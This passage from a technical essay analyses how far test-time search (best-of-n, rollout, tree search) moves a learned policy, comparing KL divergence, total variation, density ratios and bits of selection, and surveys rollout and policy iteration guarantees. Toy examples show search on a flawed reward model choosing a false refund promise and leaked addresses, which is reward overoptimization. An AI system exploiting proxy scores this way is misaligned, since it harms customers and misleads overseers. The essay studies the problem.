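# How much extra optimization pressure test-time search adds to a learned policy

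## Learned policies, search at the time of use, and what optimization pressure means

Test-time search means having a trained model generate several options for the case at hand, scoring them, and acting on one that scores well, rather than acting directly on the model's first output. Game-playing programs have worked this way for decades, and developers of language models now use it for mathematical problems, computer code and ordinary requests. Search often improves results, but it also moves behaviour away from what the model would do alone and towards options that score well, and the score is usually only an estimate of what the designers want.

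### Policies and what search adds to them

A policy is a rule that gives a probability to each action or answer in each situation. A chess program's policy gives probabilities to the moves available in a board position, and a language model's policy gives probabilities to the pieces of text that could answer a prompt. The rule is usually a neural network, and researchers call such a learned policy "amortized". To amortize a cost is to spread it out, as Amos (2022) explains in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*. Training does the work of finding good solutions across many example situations, so each later situation needs only a quick pass through the network. In one of Amos's examples, the amortized part of a small image model handles a batch of 1,024 optimization problems in 0.4 milliseconds, while solving them from scratch to the same quality takes 8 seconds. However, a fully amortized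 model, in Amos's definition, has no access to the objective when it produces its answer, so it cannot check that answer against the goal.

Search reintroduces a score at the time of use. Suppose a shop uses a language model to answer customers' e-mails. The shop can have the model write one reply and send it, or it can have the model write sixteen drafts, use a second network to score each for helpfulness, and send the draft with the highest score. The model's weights are the same either way, but customers receive a different mix of replies. The model alone is the base policy. The mix of replies produced by drafting, scoring and choosing is the search policy, and one can compare the two like any other pair of policies.

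The shop uses best-of-n sampling, which draws n complete answers from the base policy and returns the one with the highest score. Beam search scores answers before they are finished. At each step it extends a set of partial answers, scores the extensions and keeps a fixed number of them. *LATTS* (2025) describes a lookahead variant that continues each partial answer a few steps further before scoring it. Tree search records the branches it has tried and directs more computation to those that have scored well so far. Its best-known form is Monte Carlo tree search, which estimates the value of a branch from simulated continuations. Rollout estimates the result of taking each candidate action once and then following the base policy, and chooses the action with the best estimate. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On-Line Policy Iteration with Trajectory-Driven Policy Generation*, describe rollout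 as a single round of policy iteration, a classical procedure that evaluates a policy and then improves it, performed only for the states the system encounters.

The gains from search can be large. *Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving* (2026) reports that a 3-billion-parameter language model, searching with a process reward model (a network that scores each intermediate step), nearly matches the accuracy of a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family on three sets of math problems. It distinguishes this "external" use of computation from an "internal" one, in which the model writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Here, internal reasoning counts as part of the base policy because no outside score is used to choose among its outputs.

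Beren Millidge's essay *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* (2022) argues that a planner with enough computation can depart from its earlier behaviour without limit, whereas an amortized policy will tend to stay near the behaviour it learned. The claim about planners is plausible when the planner can examine every legal move, even those the base policy is unlikely to make. It does not apply to best-of-n, which can only return answers sampled from the base policy. Many practical systems fall between these two cases because they use a learned policy to propose options and a planner to compare them.

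### The score and what it stands for

The proxy reward is the score that the search maximizes, and the true reward is the quality that the designers care about. In the shop, the proxy reward is the output of a reward model, a network trained to score replies, often from people's choices between pairs of replies. The true reward is whether the customer gets correct and useful help. Measuring true reward is usually expensive, so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large "gold" reward model in its place and trained smaller proxy models on the gold model's judgements. They call it overoptimization when further optimizing the proxy lowers the true reward.

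The distance between proxy and true reward varies with the task. *Review of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies* (2025) distinguishes selection by automatic verifiers, such as unit tests for code and proof checkers for mathematics, from selection by reward models or majority vote where no verifier exists. A wrong answer is unlikely to pass a proof checker if the theorem is stated correctly, but it is more likely to pass unit tests, because a program can fail on inputs that the tests don't cover.

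### Three ways to measure distance

An example helps make "how far" exact. A customer asks the shop whether she can return a jacket after forty days. The shop's rule allows store credit. The base policy gives one of three replies. The search draws two drafts from it and sends the one with the higher proxy reward. The reward model gives its top score to the most generous reply, which is false.

| Reply | Base policy | Best of two | Ratio | Proxy reward | True reward |
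|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Please ask in the store" | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| "You can have store credit" (correct) | 0.30 | 0.39 | 1.3 | 2 | 2 |
| "You can have a full refund" (false) | 0.20 | 0.36 | 1.8 | 3 | 0 |

The search sends the vague reply only if both drafts are vague, which has probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. It sends the false promise if at least one draft contains it, which has probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36. It sends the correct reply with the remaining probability, 0.39.

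Write b(y) for the base probability of a reply y and s(y) for its probability under search. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, is the average of ln(s(y)/b(y)) over the replies that the search policy produces. Its unit with natural logarithms is the nat, about 1.44 bits. Here it is

0.25 ln 0.5 + 0.39 ln 1.3 + 0.36 ln 1.8 ≈ −0.173 + 0.102 + 0.212 ≈ 0.14 nats.

The order matters: averaging the opposite log ratio over the base policy's replies gives the reverse divergence, about 0.15 nats.

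Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, which here is (0.25 + 0.09 + 0.16) / 2 = 0.25. It equals the largest change that search makes to the probability of any set of replies. If true reward lies between 0 and 1, search can change its average by at most this amount.

The largest density ratio is the greatest factor by which search multiplies the probability of any single reply, here 1.8. *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (2025) uses its logarithm, which it calls the Rényi divergence of infinite order. If this ratio is at most M, a failure that has probability p under the base policy has probability at most M times p under search.

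These quantities constrain one another. KL divergence never exceeds the logarithm of the largest density ratio (0.14 against ln 1.8 ≈ 0.59), and total variation never exceeds the square root of half the KL divergence (0.25 against about 0.27). These bounds do not work in reverse, so a search can have a tiny KL divergence and a large density ratio. If search gives any probability to an action that the base policy never takes, both KL divergence and the density ratio become infinite, while total variation stays at or below 1. This happens easily in control, where many policies are deterministic. A language model normally gives every possible text positive probability, but Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that a text can still be too unlikely to appear in any practical number of draws.

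### Five candidates for "optimization pressure"

Writers on AI use "optimization pressure" loosely to mean how hard a process pushes towards high scores. At least five quantities could serve as a precise definition.

Compute spent is the easiest measure to record, whether as drafts written, branches expanded, or seconds used. But a search can use compute without changing the distribution of outputs. If the reward model gives all sixteen drafts the same score, the shop's customers receive exactly the mix of replies that the base policy would have produced without search.

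Bits of selection come from *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), an essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. If an unoptimized draw has probability p of doing at least as well as a given outcome, that outcome is worth log₂(1/p) bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives the example of the second best of eight equally likely outcomes, which is worth 2 bits. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay objected that the formula does not include the number of trials. Another distinguished "power", the result an observer can see, from "effort", which is commonly called "pressure" and depends on how the search works.

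In the jacket example, with outcomes ranked by proxy reward, the vague reply is worth 0 bits, the correct one 1 bit and the false promise 2.3 bits. The search policy averages 1.23 bits and the base policy 0.76, so search adds 0.46. However, a ranking ignores how large the differences in reward are. When outcomes are ranked by true reward instead, search still raises the average, from 0.68 to 0.76 bits, even though mean true reward falls from 1.10 to 1.03. The average rises because the correct reply becomes more common, and it does not reflect how much the extra false promises lower true reward.

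KL divergence is the usual measure for language models. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives the common reason for using it, which is that a small divergence suggests search has largely preserved the base policy's capabilities. KL divergence is also convenient for best-of-n because it has a simple upper bound in terms of n.

The largest density ratio replaces KL's average with a worst case. It is the natural measure when the concern is one rare, serious failure, but it is hard to estimate from samples because the answer with the largest ratio may not be among them.

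Gain in proxy reward measures what the search maximizes, and Gao and colleagues suggest proxy score as an alternative to KL for comparing methods. In the jacket example, the mean rises from 1.70 to 2.11, a gain of 0.41. The gain depends on the units of the score, and it can keep rising after more search has stopped helping. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) contains a toy case in which proxy scores are uniform between 0 and 1 and true reward peaks a little below the top. Calculating from its formula shows that mean true reward under best-of-n rises until n is 12 or 13 and falls below half its peak by n = 80. Between the peak and n = 80, mean proxy reward rises from 0.92 to 0.99.

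### Two test cases

Gao and colleagues raise two problems with using KL to measure optimization. Some changes to a policy increase KL without changing the proxy or gold reward, and a very small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially. Both cases are easy to build in the shop, and we can use them to test the other measures too.

For the change of style, suppose that each reply involves ten independent style choices, such as British or American spelling and "Hello" or "Good day", and that the base policy picks either option with equal probability. The shop now fixes all ten with a line in the model's instructions. Neither the proxy reward nor the true reward depends on any of these choices, but the KL divergence is 10 ln 2, or 6.9 nats. Gao and colleagues give about 6 nats for best-of-n with a thousand draws.

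For the targeted change, suppose that one reply in a thousand discloses another customer's address. Suppose also that the reward model scores such replies slightly higher because they look specific, and scores all other replies equally. Best-of-ten, with ties broken at random, sends a disclosing reply whenever at least one of the ten drafts contains an address, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or almost exactly one in a hundred. Over a million e-mails, disclosures rise from about 1,000 to about 10,000. The KL divergence is 0.014 nats, a five-hundredth of the divergence for the change of style.

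| Measure | Jacket, best of two | Change of style | Address, best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute spent | 2 drafts | 1 draft | 10 drafts |
| Bits of selection added, on average | 0.46 | 0 | 0.09 |
| KL divergence | 0.14 nats | 6.9 nats | 0.014 nats |
| Largest density ratio | 1.8 | 1,024 | about 10 |
| Gain in proxy reward | 0.41 | 0 | 0.009 (if an address adds 1 point) |

KL divergence ranks the change of style above the disclosure of addresses, although the disclosures have worse consequences. Total variation does the same, at 0.999 for the style and 0.009 for the addresses. Average bits and proxy gain are correctly zero for the change of style, but they are also close to zero for the disclosures, because averaging over all replies dilutes an event that occurs in one per cent of them. The density ratio flags the disclosures, but it is a hundred times higher for the harmless change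 of spelling and greeting. Compute happens to put the two cases in the right order, but choosing among the same ten drafts with an uninformative score would have used as much compute and changed nothing.

The choice of measure should depend on its use. An engineer setting a budget needs to measure compute. Someone asking whether a model still writes and reasons roughly as it did can use KL, but a guarantee against a rare disaster requires a cap on the density ratio or a direct bound on the probability of that event. Gao and colleagues found that KL grows at very different rates under reinforcement learning and best-of-n, and they advise against using KL to compare the two.

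Every one of these figures except compute also depends on a baseline, which *Towards Measures of Optimisation* calls the default distribution. A commenter there gives the example of a taco, which is easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert, so getting one represents almost no optimization in Berkeley and many bits in the desert. For test-time search, the natural default is the base policy, but more than one policy may qualify. Imagine a language model that makes the false refund promise 20% of the time before reward training and 90% of the time afterwards. Best-of-two on the trained model raises this to 99%. Search has multiplied the probability of the promise by 1.1 relative to the trained model, while training and search together have multiplied it by nearly 5 relative to the original model. "Extra" pressure is therefore meaningful only relative to a specified base policy, and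 the specification should include the prompt and sampling settings, because changing either changes the probabilities.

### Distance moved and errors exploited

None of the five measures uses the true reward, so they can show how far search moves behaviour but not whether the movement exploits errors in the score. Suppose the shop in the jacket example did give full refunds after forty days, and the three replies and their scores stayed the same. True reward would then equal proxy reward for every reply. The search policy would not change, and neither would its KL divergence, density ratio, bits or proxy gain. But search would raise mean true reward by 0.41 instead of lowering it by 0.07.

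Wahi argues for the same separation and answers the second question with the proxy gap, which is mean proxy reward minus mean true reward, with both on a common scale. Subtracting the base policy's gap gives the amount that optimization has added. In the original jacket example, the gap grows from 0.60 to 1.08. With sixteen drafts instead of two, the false promise is sent 97% of the time and mean true reward drops to about 0.06.

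Errors in the score do harm when they change the ranking among answers the search can reach. Wahi observes that if the proxy overstates the reward of every answer by the same amount, however large, it still ranks answers exactly as the true reward does, so best-of-n loses nothing by using it. Harmful errors can occur very close to the base policy's ordinary behaviour, as they did with the disclosed addresses, and a search can also move far from that behaviour while the score remains accurate.

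The two questions meet in a theorem from *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026). It concerns policies that reweight a starting policy by the exponential of β times a score, where a larger β means harder optimization. Let h be the true reward and r the surrogate on which the designers optimize. The loss from using r in place of h, measured on the reward-maximizing objective with its penalty for leaving the starting policy, is at most

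(β/2) × M × Var(h − r).

The variance is that of the scoring error under some reference distribution of answers. M is the largest density ratio, relative to that distribution, of any policy on the path between the policies optimal for r and h. M measures distance from the reference distribution, while the variance measures how much the error varies across answers. A constant error has zero variance, which agrees with Wahi's observation. The result covers exponential reweighting and does not automatically extend to best-of-n or tree search. It is also an upper bound, so a large M does not show whether the policy has moved towards the answers that the score gets wrong.

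## What rollout and policy iteration theory guarantees, and what it leaves unbounded

In many tasks, the value of each decision depends on the decisions that follow. The shop's model may ask a customer for an order number before it answers, which helps only if it then uses the number well. The classical guarantees about adding search to a given policy come from dynamic programming, the mathematics of such sequences of decisions. They establish that, under stated conditions, search obtains at least as much reward as the base policy, but they don't limit how much its behavior can differ from the base policy's.

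### Values and the Bellman equation

A state contains everything about the situation that affects what happens next, such as the conversation so far. In state x the policy takes an action u, earns a reward r(x, u) and moves to a next state x′, which may depend on chance. A discount factor α, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards, so a reward t steps away counts α^t times its size. The value V_b(x) of a base policy b is the expected discounted sum of the rewards it earns from x onwards. It equals the next reward plus the discounted value of the next state:

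V_b(x) = E[r(x, u) + α V_b(x′)], where b chooses u.

Computing V_b is policy evaluation. The best value that any policy can achieve satisfies the Bellman equation, which puts the best action in place of b's action:

V_best(x) = max over u of E[r(x, u) + α V_best(x′)].

Solving this equation exactly means working through every state, which is impossible for chess or for text. Policy iteration approaches the solution in rounds. The improvement step of each round switches, in every state, to the action with the highest

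Q_b(x, u) = E[r(x, u) + α V_b(x′)],

which is the value of taking u once and following b afterwards. Rollout makes this switch only in the states that the system meets, and it usually estimates Q_b by simulation. Chang (2021), in *On-line Policy Iteration with Policy Switching for Markov Decision Processes*, notes that this takes two layers of averaging when chance plays a part: the program must sample possible next states and then simulate the base policy from each of them.

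Suppose that α is 0.9 and that the shop's base policy answers a first message at once, which earns 1 and ends the conversation. Asking for the order number would try the customer's patience, for a reward of −0.2, and lead to a second message. There the base policy would quote the general rule and earn 1.5, although looking up the order would earn 2. On the first message, rollout compares 1 for answering with −0.2 + 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.15 for asking, so it asks. On the second, it compares 1.5 with 2 and looks up the order. The conversation is then worth −0.2 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.6, more than the predicted 1.15, which was calculated as if the base policy would finish the conversation.

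### Why exact rollout never does worse than its base policy

The same ordering, with the base policy's value lowest and the achieved value highest, holds in general. Let s be the rollout policy. In every state s takes the action with the highest Q_b, and a maximum is at least as large as the average over b's actions. So, with s choosing the action in the starting state x₀,

V_b(x₀) ≤ E[r₀ + α V_b(x₁)].

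The inequality also holds in x₁, and applying it there gives

V_b(x₀) ≤ E[r₀ + α r₁ + α² V_b(x₂)].

After k applications, the right-hand side contains k rewards earned by s, plus α^k V_b(x_k). If rewards are bounded, the last term goes to zero as k grows and the rest becomes V_s(x₀), so V_s(x₀) ≥ V_b(x₀) for every starting state x₀. *Rollout-Based Approximate Dynamic Programming for MDPs with Information-Theoretic Constraints* (2025) proves the version for a fixed number of steps by working backwards from the last step.

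The proof only requires the chosen action to score at least as well as the base policy's own action, so a search can examine a short list of candidates as long as that action is included. If the base policy randomizes, including one action drawn from it is enough to preserve the guarantee on average. Li and colleagues use this to control systems with several moving parts by adjusting one part at a time, so ten settings for each of six joints take 60 comparisons instead of a million.

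*Most Likely Sequence Generation for n-Grams, Transformers, HMMs, and Markov Chains* (Li and Bertsekas, 2024) applies rollout to next-word probabilities to look for the most probable sequence. The base policy always takes the most probable next word. In the paper's smallest example, state 1 leads back to itself with probability p and otherwise to state 2, which always leads back to state 1. With p = 0.55 and ten steps, the base policy stays in state 1 and produces a sequence with probability 0.55¹⁰, or about 0.0025. Rollout alternates between the two states and produces a sequence with probability 0.45⁵, or about 0.018, which is the highest possible.

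Chang stresses that the guarantee compares the rollout policy only with the base policy that the program simulated. If one base policy is better than another, no known result ensures that rolling out the better one gives the better search policy.

### One-step lookahead as a Newton step

A single round of improvement often captures most of the available gain. *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (Bertsekas, 2024) explains this by showing that the round is a step of Newton's method, which solves an equation by replacing its curve with a tangent and solving for the tangent. For a fixed policy, the evaluation equation is linear, so its graph is a straight line in the simplest case. The Bellman equation takes the best over all policies, so its graph is the curve that follows the best line at each point. One-step lookahead starts from an estimate of the value function and picks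 the policy whose line is tangent to the curve at that estimate. Solving that line's equation gives the policy's true value.

Bertsekas illustrates this with a system whose state is one number, which could be a trolley's distance x from a mark. With all constants set to 1, the controller adds a push u to the position at each step and pays x² + u². It minimizes total cost, without discounting. The best policy's total cost from x is K times x², where K solves K = 1 + K/(1 + K) and is about 1.618. Starting from an estimate of K, lookahead gives these results:

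| Estimate of K | Lookahead | True K of the resulting policy | Excess over the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | one step | 1.667 | 3% |
| 1 | two steps | 1.619 | 0.06% |
| 0 | one step | infinite | unlimited |
| 0 | two steps | 1.667 | 3% |

An estimate that is 38% too low produces a policy only 3% worse than the best. Newton's method typically behaves this way near a solution, where the new error is roughly proportional to the square of the old one. An estimate of zero is too far from the solution for this to work. Pushing the trolley then appears to have no benefit, so the controller never moves it and the cost accumulates forever.

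A second step of lookahead fixes this, because lookahead of depth ℓ applies the Bellman operator ℓ − 1 times to the estimate before taking the Newton step. Deeper lookahead therefore starts that step closer to the solution and tolerates worse estimates. Bertsekas adds that with finitely many states and actions and α below 1, a long enough lookahead gives an optimal policy regardless of the estimate. Li and Bertsekas report that longer lookahead almost always helps in practice but does worse in some artificial examples.

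Bertsekas concludes that the Newton step taken during use largely determines the quality of the final policy and that training matters less. He cites the game program AlphaZero, which plays much better with search than with its trained network alone. Chang is more cautious because Newton's method converges quickly only from a good starting point, and designers have no general way to check whether a base policy provides one, since they do not know V_best. Under both views, the search policy can end up near the optimum for its reward and far from the base policy.

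### When the values are only estimates

Programs rarely know values exactly. Let ε be the largest error in the estimate of V_best over all states. One-step lookahead multiplies the estimate by α, so each action's score is wrong by at most αε. The chosen action can then be worse than the best one by at most 2αε, if its own score is too high and the best action's score is too low. The same loss can recur at every step, and its discounted sum is 2αε/(1 − α), a bound that *TD-M(PC)²* (2025) lists among its lemmas. Longer lookahead helps because each application of the Bellman equation shrinks the largest error by a factor of α, as Winnicki and Srikant (2023) note in *On The Convergence Of Policy Iteration-Based Reinforcement Learning*. With lookahead depth ℓ, the policy's loss relative to the best policy is at most

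2α^ℓ/(1 − α) × ε.

For α = 0.9, the multiplier is 18 at depth 1 and 7.0 at depth 10. If the value estimate is wrong by up to 0.1, the policy can lose up to 1.8 with one step of lookahead and up to 0.70 with ten. For comparison, a policy that earns 1 at every step has a value of 10. The bound first falls below the value error at depth 29.

These are worst-case bounds. Hansson and Wahlberg (2026), in *Occupation-Weighted Performance Bounds for Rollout Policies in Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, examine how pessimistic they need to be for problems that end when the system reaches a goal. They construct a deterministic problem that comes arbitrarily close to the factor of two, so that factor cannot shrink in general. But their own bound counts errors only in states that can occur one transition after a state the search policy visits, so even large errors elsewhere do not affect it.

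They also find that when the task is to reach the goal in the fewest steps, the search policy is certain to arrive eventually if the value error is below one half everywhere, and that no larger threshold works. A state one step nearer the goal has exactly one fewer step remaining, so overestimating its distance by one half and underestimating the current state's distance by one half makes staying put look as good as moving.

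All of these bounds assume that the search can predict the consequences of its actions. For the depth-ℓ formula, the program must know the rewards and next-state probabilities exactly, and it must find the true maximum over action sequences. When the program only writes text, it knows the next state exactly, because that state is the current text plus the chosen word. In a conversation, it must also predict what the customer will write. *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (2020) extends the analysis to an inaccurate model of the world, and *TD-M(PC)²* restates the result with separate terms for model error, imperfect optimization and value error. Deeper lookahead shrinks the value term, but model errors accumulate over the simulated steps. If each predicted transition can be off by 0.02 in total variation, a prediction ten steps ahead can be off by as much as 0.2.

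Monte Carlo tree search only approximates the maximization. Jiang, Ekwedike and Liu (2018), in *Feedback-Based Tree Search for Reinforcement Learning*, therefore assume that enough iterations bring the search's value estimate within a chosen tolerance with high probability, and derive performance guarantees from that. They also assume, but do not prove, a limit on one of the measures of distance, the density ratios between the states that policies can reach and the states used for training.

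### When repeated improvement keeps its guarantee

A system can also treat its search policy as a new base policy and improve it again. With exact values, each round improves the policy or leaves it unchanged, and Li and colleagues prove that a problem with N steps needs at most N rounds to reach the optimum. With approximate values, *TD-M(PC)²* bounds the long-run loss at 2α/(1 − α)² times the largest evaluation error. At α = 0.9 the multiplier is 180, ten times the figure for a single step.

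*Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration Beyond the Tabular Case* (Eshwar, Thoppe and colleagues, 2025) describes how policy iteration can fail when a network estimates values in place of a complete table. Errors in evaluation corrupt the next policy, and the process can diverge or oscillate between poor policies even with unlimited data. The paper's method considers only estimates that the network can represent and that one step of the current policy's evaluation equation would not lower anywhere. From these, it picks the one farthest above the previous estimate. If the initial estimate also meets the evaluation condition, later estimates never fall and never exceed the policy's true value. A new policy may still do worse than the old one, but the estimates give a lower bound on its value, and that bound never falls.

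Li and colleagues (November 2026) treat the on-line case, in which a system repeats one task from the same starting point and improves between attempts. On each attempt, the program runs rollout along the path it follows, then trains a new policy on that path to use as the base policy for the next attempt. The cost from the starting state never rises if the current policy's action is among the candidates at every step and the newly trained policy exactly reproduces the improved path in the states along that path. They call the second condition consistency and build a neural network that satisfies it.

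A five-state example shows why consistency matters. The original policy has a cost of 20, and rollout finds the optimal path, with a cost of 15. The newly trained policy follows this path for one step and then chooses a different action. An ordinary network that imitates the path only approximately can fail in the same way.

The result is narrower than the guarantee for exact policy iteration. It covers only deterministic systems and a single starting state, and the new policy may be worse from other states. When chance affects the outcome, reproducing one observed path does not guarantee a better average outcome.

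### A tiny gain can reverse behaviour

Suppose that in some state, taking action A and then following the base policy is worth 1.000, while taking action B and then following the base policy is worth 1.001. Rollout always takes B, even if the base policy rarely does.

| Base probability of B | Gain in value from the switch | Total variation | Largest density ratio | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
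| 0.5 | 0.0005 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.69 nats |
| 0.01 | 0.00099 | 0.99 | 100 | 4.6 nats |
| 0.000001 | 0.001 | nearly 1 | 1,000,000 | 13.8 nats |
| 0 | 0.001 | 1 | infinite | infinite |

The gain never exceeds a thousandth, but the KL divergence has no upper limit. The reverse divergence is infinite in every row because rollout never takes A and the base policy does. Performance bounds don't limit either divergence, since both actions satisfy them easily. Two policies can even have identical values and behave differently. In the trolley example, the controller derived from an estimate of K = 1 pushes the trolley halfway back at each step, and the one derived from K = 3 pushes it three quarters of the way. Both controllers have a true K of 1.667.

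The switch is also sensitive to small estimation errors. If the estimate for A rises by 0.002, rollout returns entirely to A. An error of that size would reduce value very little, but it would change what the system does.

The case in the last row of the table arises whenever a search enumerates actions and the base policy excludes some of them. In Li and Bertsekas's two-state example, the base policy never enters state 2 but rollout goes there on every other step, so the KL divergence is infinite. The same sequence is not unusual under the underlying next-word probabilities, which give state 2 a 45% chance from state 1.

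Restricting the candidates can limit how far search moves from the base policy. Li and Bertsekas describe a form of rollout that uses less computation because it scores only the most probable next words. If search considers only words to which the base policy gives at least 1% probability, it can multiply the probability of any choice by at most 100, so each choice adds at most 4.6 nats. Considering the twenty most probable words does not give a fixed cap, because the twentieth may be extremely improbable.

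### Small steps and the states they lead to

Another way to restore a bound is to adopt the improved policy only partially. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proposed conservative policy iteration for cases in which an improved policy g chooses well in most states but badly in some. In every state, the new policy follows g with a small probability w and the base policy otherwise. If g chooses action B, which the base policy takes with probability 0.01, then with w = 0.1 the new policy takes B with probability 0.109. Its KL divergence from the base policy is 0.17 nats, compared with 4.6 for following g all the time.

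Mixing a new policy into the base policy with weight w caps the total variation between the mixture and the base at w in each state. It also caps KL(base ‖ mixture) at ln(1/(1 − w)), or 0.105 nats for w = 0.1, because every action keeps at least 90% of its base probability. But if the new policy takes action B and the base policy never does, KL(mixture ‖ base), the direction usually reported, is infinite even at w = 0.001.

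The effect of such a change on reward follows from Kakade and Langford's performance difference lemma. The advantage of an action is Q_b(x, u) − V_b(x), the amount by which taking it once beats the base policy. For any new policy s,

V_s(x₀) − V_b(x₀) = E[sum over t of α^t × (advantage of s's action at step t)],

where the average runs over the states that s visits. In the shop's conversation, asking has an advantage of 0.15 and looking up the order has an advantage of 0.5. The sum 0.15 + 0.9 × 0.5 is 0.6, which is exactly the gain from 1 to 1.6. The proof adds and subtracts V_b in each state along the path, so that all terms except the first cancel.

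The lemma is exact, but its average runs over the new policy's states, and designers usually have data only from the base policy's. A policy that differs slightly in each state can drift over time into states that the base policy seldom meets. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) bounds this drift by the average difference between the policies. In the simplest case of a formula from *Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization* (2022), the total variation between the two discounted distributions of visited states is at most

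α/(1 − α) × (mean total variation between the policies in each state),

with the mean taken over the base policy's states. At α = 0.9 the factor is 9. A mixture with w = 0.01 can shift the distribution of states by at most 0.09. A full switch in every state can make the right-hand side as large as 9, which means nothing, because total variation never exceeds 1. For ordinary rollout the bound is often empty in this way.

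Kakade and Langford combine the lemma with a similar argument about drift. Let A be the average advantage of g over the states that b visits, and let ε now be the size of g's largest expected advantage or disadvantage in any one state. The mixture improves on b by at least

w/(1 − α) × (A − 2wαε/(1 − α(1 − w))).

The penalty grows with w. For α = 0.9, A = 0.02 and ε = 0.1, the bound guarantees a gain for any w below about 1.2%, but not for w = 1.

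*Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015) extends the result from mixtures to any new stochastic policy. The penalty becomes 4αεδ²/(1 − α)², where δ is the largest total variation in any state and ε is the largest absolute advantage. At α = 0.9 this is 360εδ², which is 0.036ε for δ = 0.01 and 360ε for a complete switch (δ = 1). *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) shows that limiting average KL divergence also gives a worst-case bound, because KL divergence limits total variation. According to *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026), either direction of KL divergence works. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) starts from the same bound to analyze methods for training language models. Such methods impose the limit during training, but a rollout procedure that takes the best-scoring action imposes none.

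Efroni, Dalal and colleagues (2018) prove in *Multiple-Step Greedy Policies in Online and Approximate Reinforcement Learning* that partly mixing in a policy that looks two or more steps ahead can lower value, even when every estimate is exact. Only switching fully to the new policy is guaranteed to be safe. In their tightrope example, crossing gives a reward of 1, falling gives −10, and anyone who hesitates on the rope falls. The base policy stays on the ground and gets 0, while two-step lookahead finds the plan of stepping on and walking across. An even mixture of the two sometimes steps on but then hesitates half of the time, so each attempt is worth 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 10 = −4.5. One-step rollout avoids this problem because it assumes that the base policy would take over on the rope and fall, so it does not step on. Designers who want deep search and small changes in behaviour therefore cannot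 rely on mixing to preserve the improvement guarantee.

Approximate values weaken the guarantee for small steps too. Eshwar and colleagues point out that the classical theory needs accurate values for essentially every state and action. A conservative version of their method accounts for the approximation error when it chooses w, which restores a bound on improvement at each step.

### Improvement in the reward that the search simulates

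The improvement proof assumes only that the reward is bounded. Li and colleagues' method can even treat the cost as a black box, as long as a program can compute it for each simulated path. If the simulation adds up the outputs of a reward model, V_b and V_s measure proxy reward, so the theorem guarantees that search does not lower proxy reward but guarantees nothing about true reward.

Suppose A, the shop's correct offer of store credit, has a proxy value of 1.000 and a true value of 2, while B, the false promise of a refund, has a proxy value of 1.001 and a true value of 0. If the base policy makes the false promise 1% of the time, rollout raises mean proxy reward by 0.00099, consistent with the proof, but lowers mean true reward from 1.98 to 0.

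A guarantee for true reward needs an additional assumption about the proxy. If the proxy and true rewards differ by at most d in every state and for every action, then a policy's proxy value and true value differ by at most d/(1 − α). Applying this bound to both the base policy and the search policy shows that exact rollout on the proxy can lower true value by at most 2d/(1 − α), or 20d at α = 0.9. Testing a reward model on the base policy's replies measures its average error on replies that the policy tends to give. This does not establish d, which must also cover replies that the base policy almost never gives, because rollout may choose one of them.

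## How far choosing the best of n answers can move behaviour

Best-of-n returns one of n answers generated by the base policy, so n alone limits how far the search policy can move from the base policy, however the answers are scored. Rollout scores each action in a list, so it can put all of its probability on an action that the base policy never takes.

### The distribution that best-of-n produces

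We can place all possible answers along a line from 0 to 1 in order of proxy reward, lowest first, and give each answer a segment as long as its base probability. In the jacket example, the vague reply runs from 0 to 0.5, the correct reply from 0.5 to 0.8, and the false promise from 0.8 to 1. Drawing from the base policy is the same as picking a point on this line uniformly at random and returning the answer whose segment contains it. Best-of-n picks n points this way and returns the answer for the one farthest to the right.

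All n points lie at or below position t with probability t^n. Let F(y) be the right-hand end of y's segment, which is the probability that a base answer scores no higher than y, and let F⁻(y) be the left-hand end. Best-of-n returns y when the rightmost point falls between the two, so

s(y) = F(y)^n − F⁻(y)^n.

Beirami and colleagues prove this for any finite set of answers with distinct scores. For two drafts, it gives the probabilities in the jacket table. Only the order of the scores matters, so the shop would send the same mix of replies if the reward model gave the false promise 300 points instead of 3.

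Now suppose that every answer is very improbable, as with long texts, so that each segment shrinks almost to a point. Search then multiplies the base probability at position t by the slope of t^n, which is n t^(n−1). For continuous rewards this ratio is exact, as Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, show. KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio over the positions that search returns:

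KL = ln n + (n − 1) × (average of ln t) = ln n − (n − 1)/n,

because ln t averages −1/n when t is the largest of n uniform draws.

| Draws n | KL formula | True KL with two equally likely answers | Highest possible win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 nats | 0.46 nats | 80% |
| 16 | 1.84 nats | 0.69 nats | 94.1% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 nats | 0.69 nats | 99.9% |
| 60,000 | 10.0 nats | 0.69 nats | 99.998% |

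The win rate is how often the search policy's answer outscores a single base answer on the proxy, with a tie counted as half a win. Beirami and colleagues prove that it is at most n/(n + 1). If n + 1 answers are drawn from the base policy, each is equally likely to be the best. The search chooses from n of them and is compared with the remaining one, so it wins with probability n/(n + 1) when there are no ties, and ties can only lower its win rate. Going from 16 draws to 1,000 therefore raises this bound by less than six percentage points, while the value of the KL formula more than triples.

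### Why the KL formula is only an upper bound

Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula is only an upper bound on the KL divergence of best-of-n. They list six papers that treated it as exact, including the overoptimization study by Gao and colleagues.

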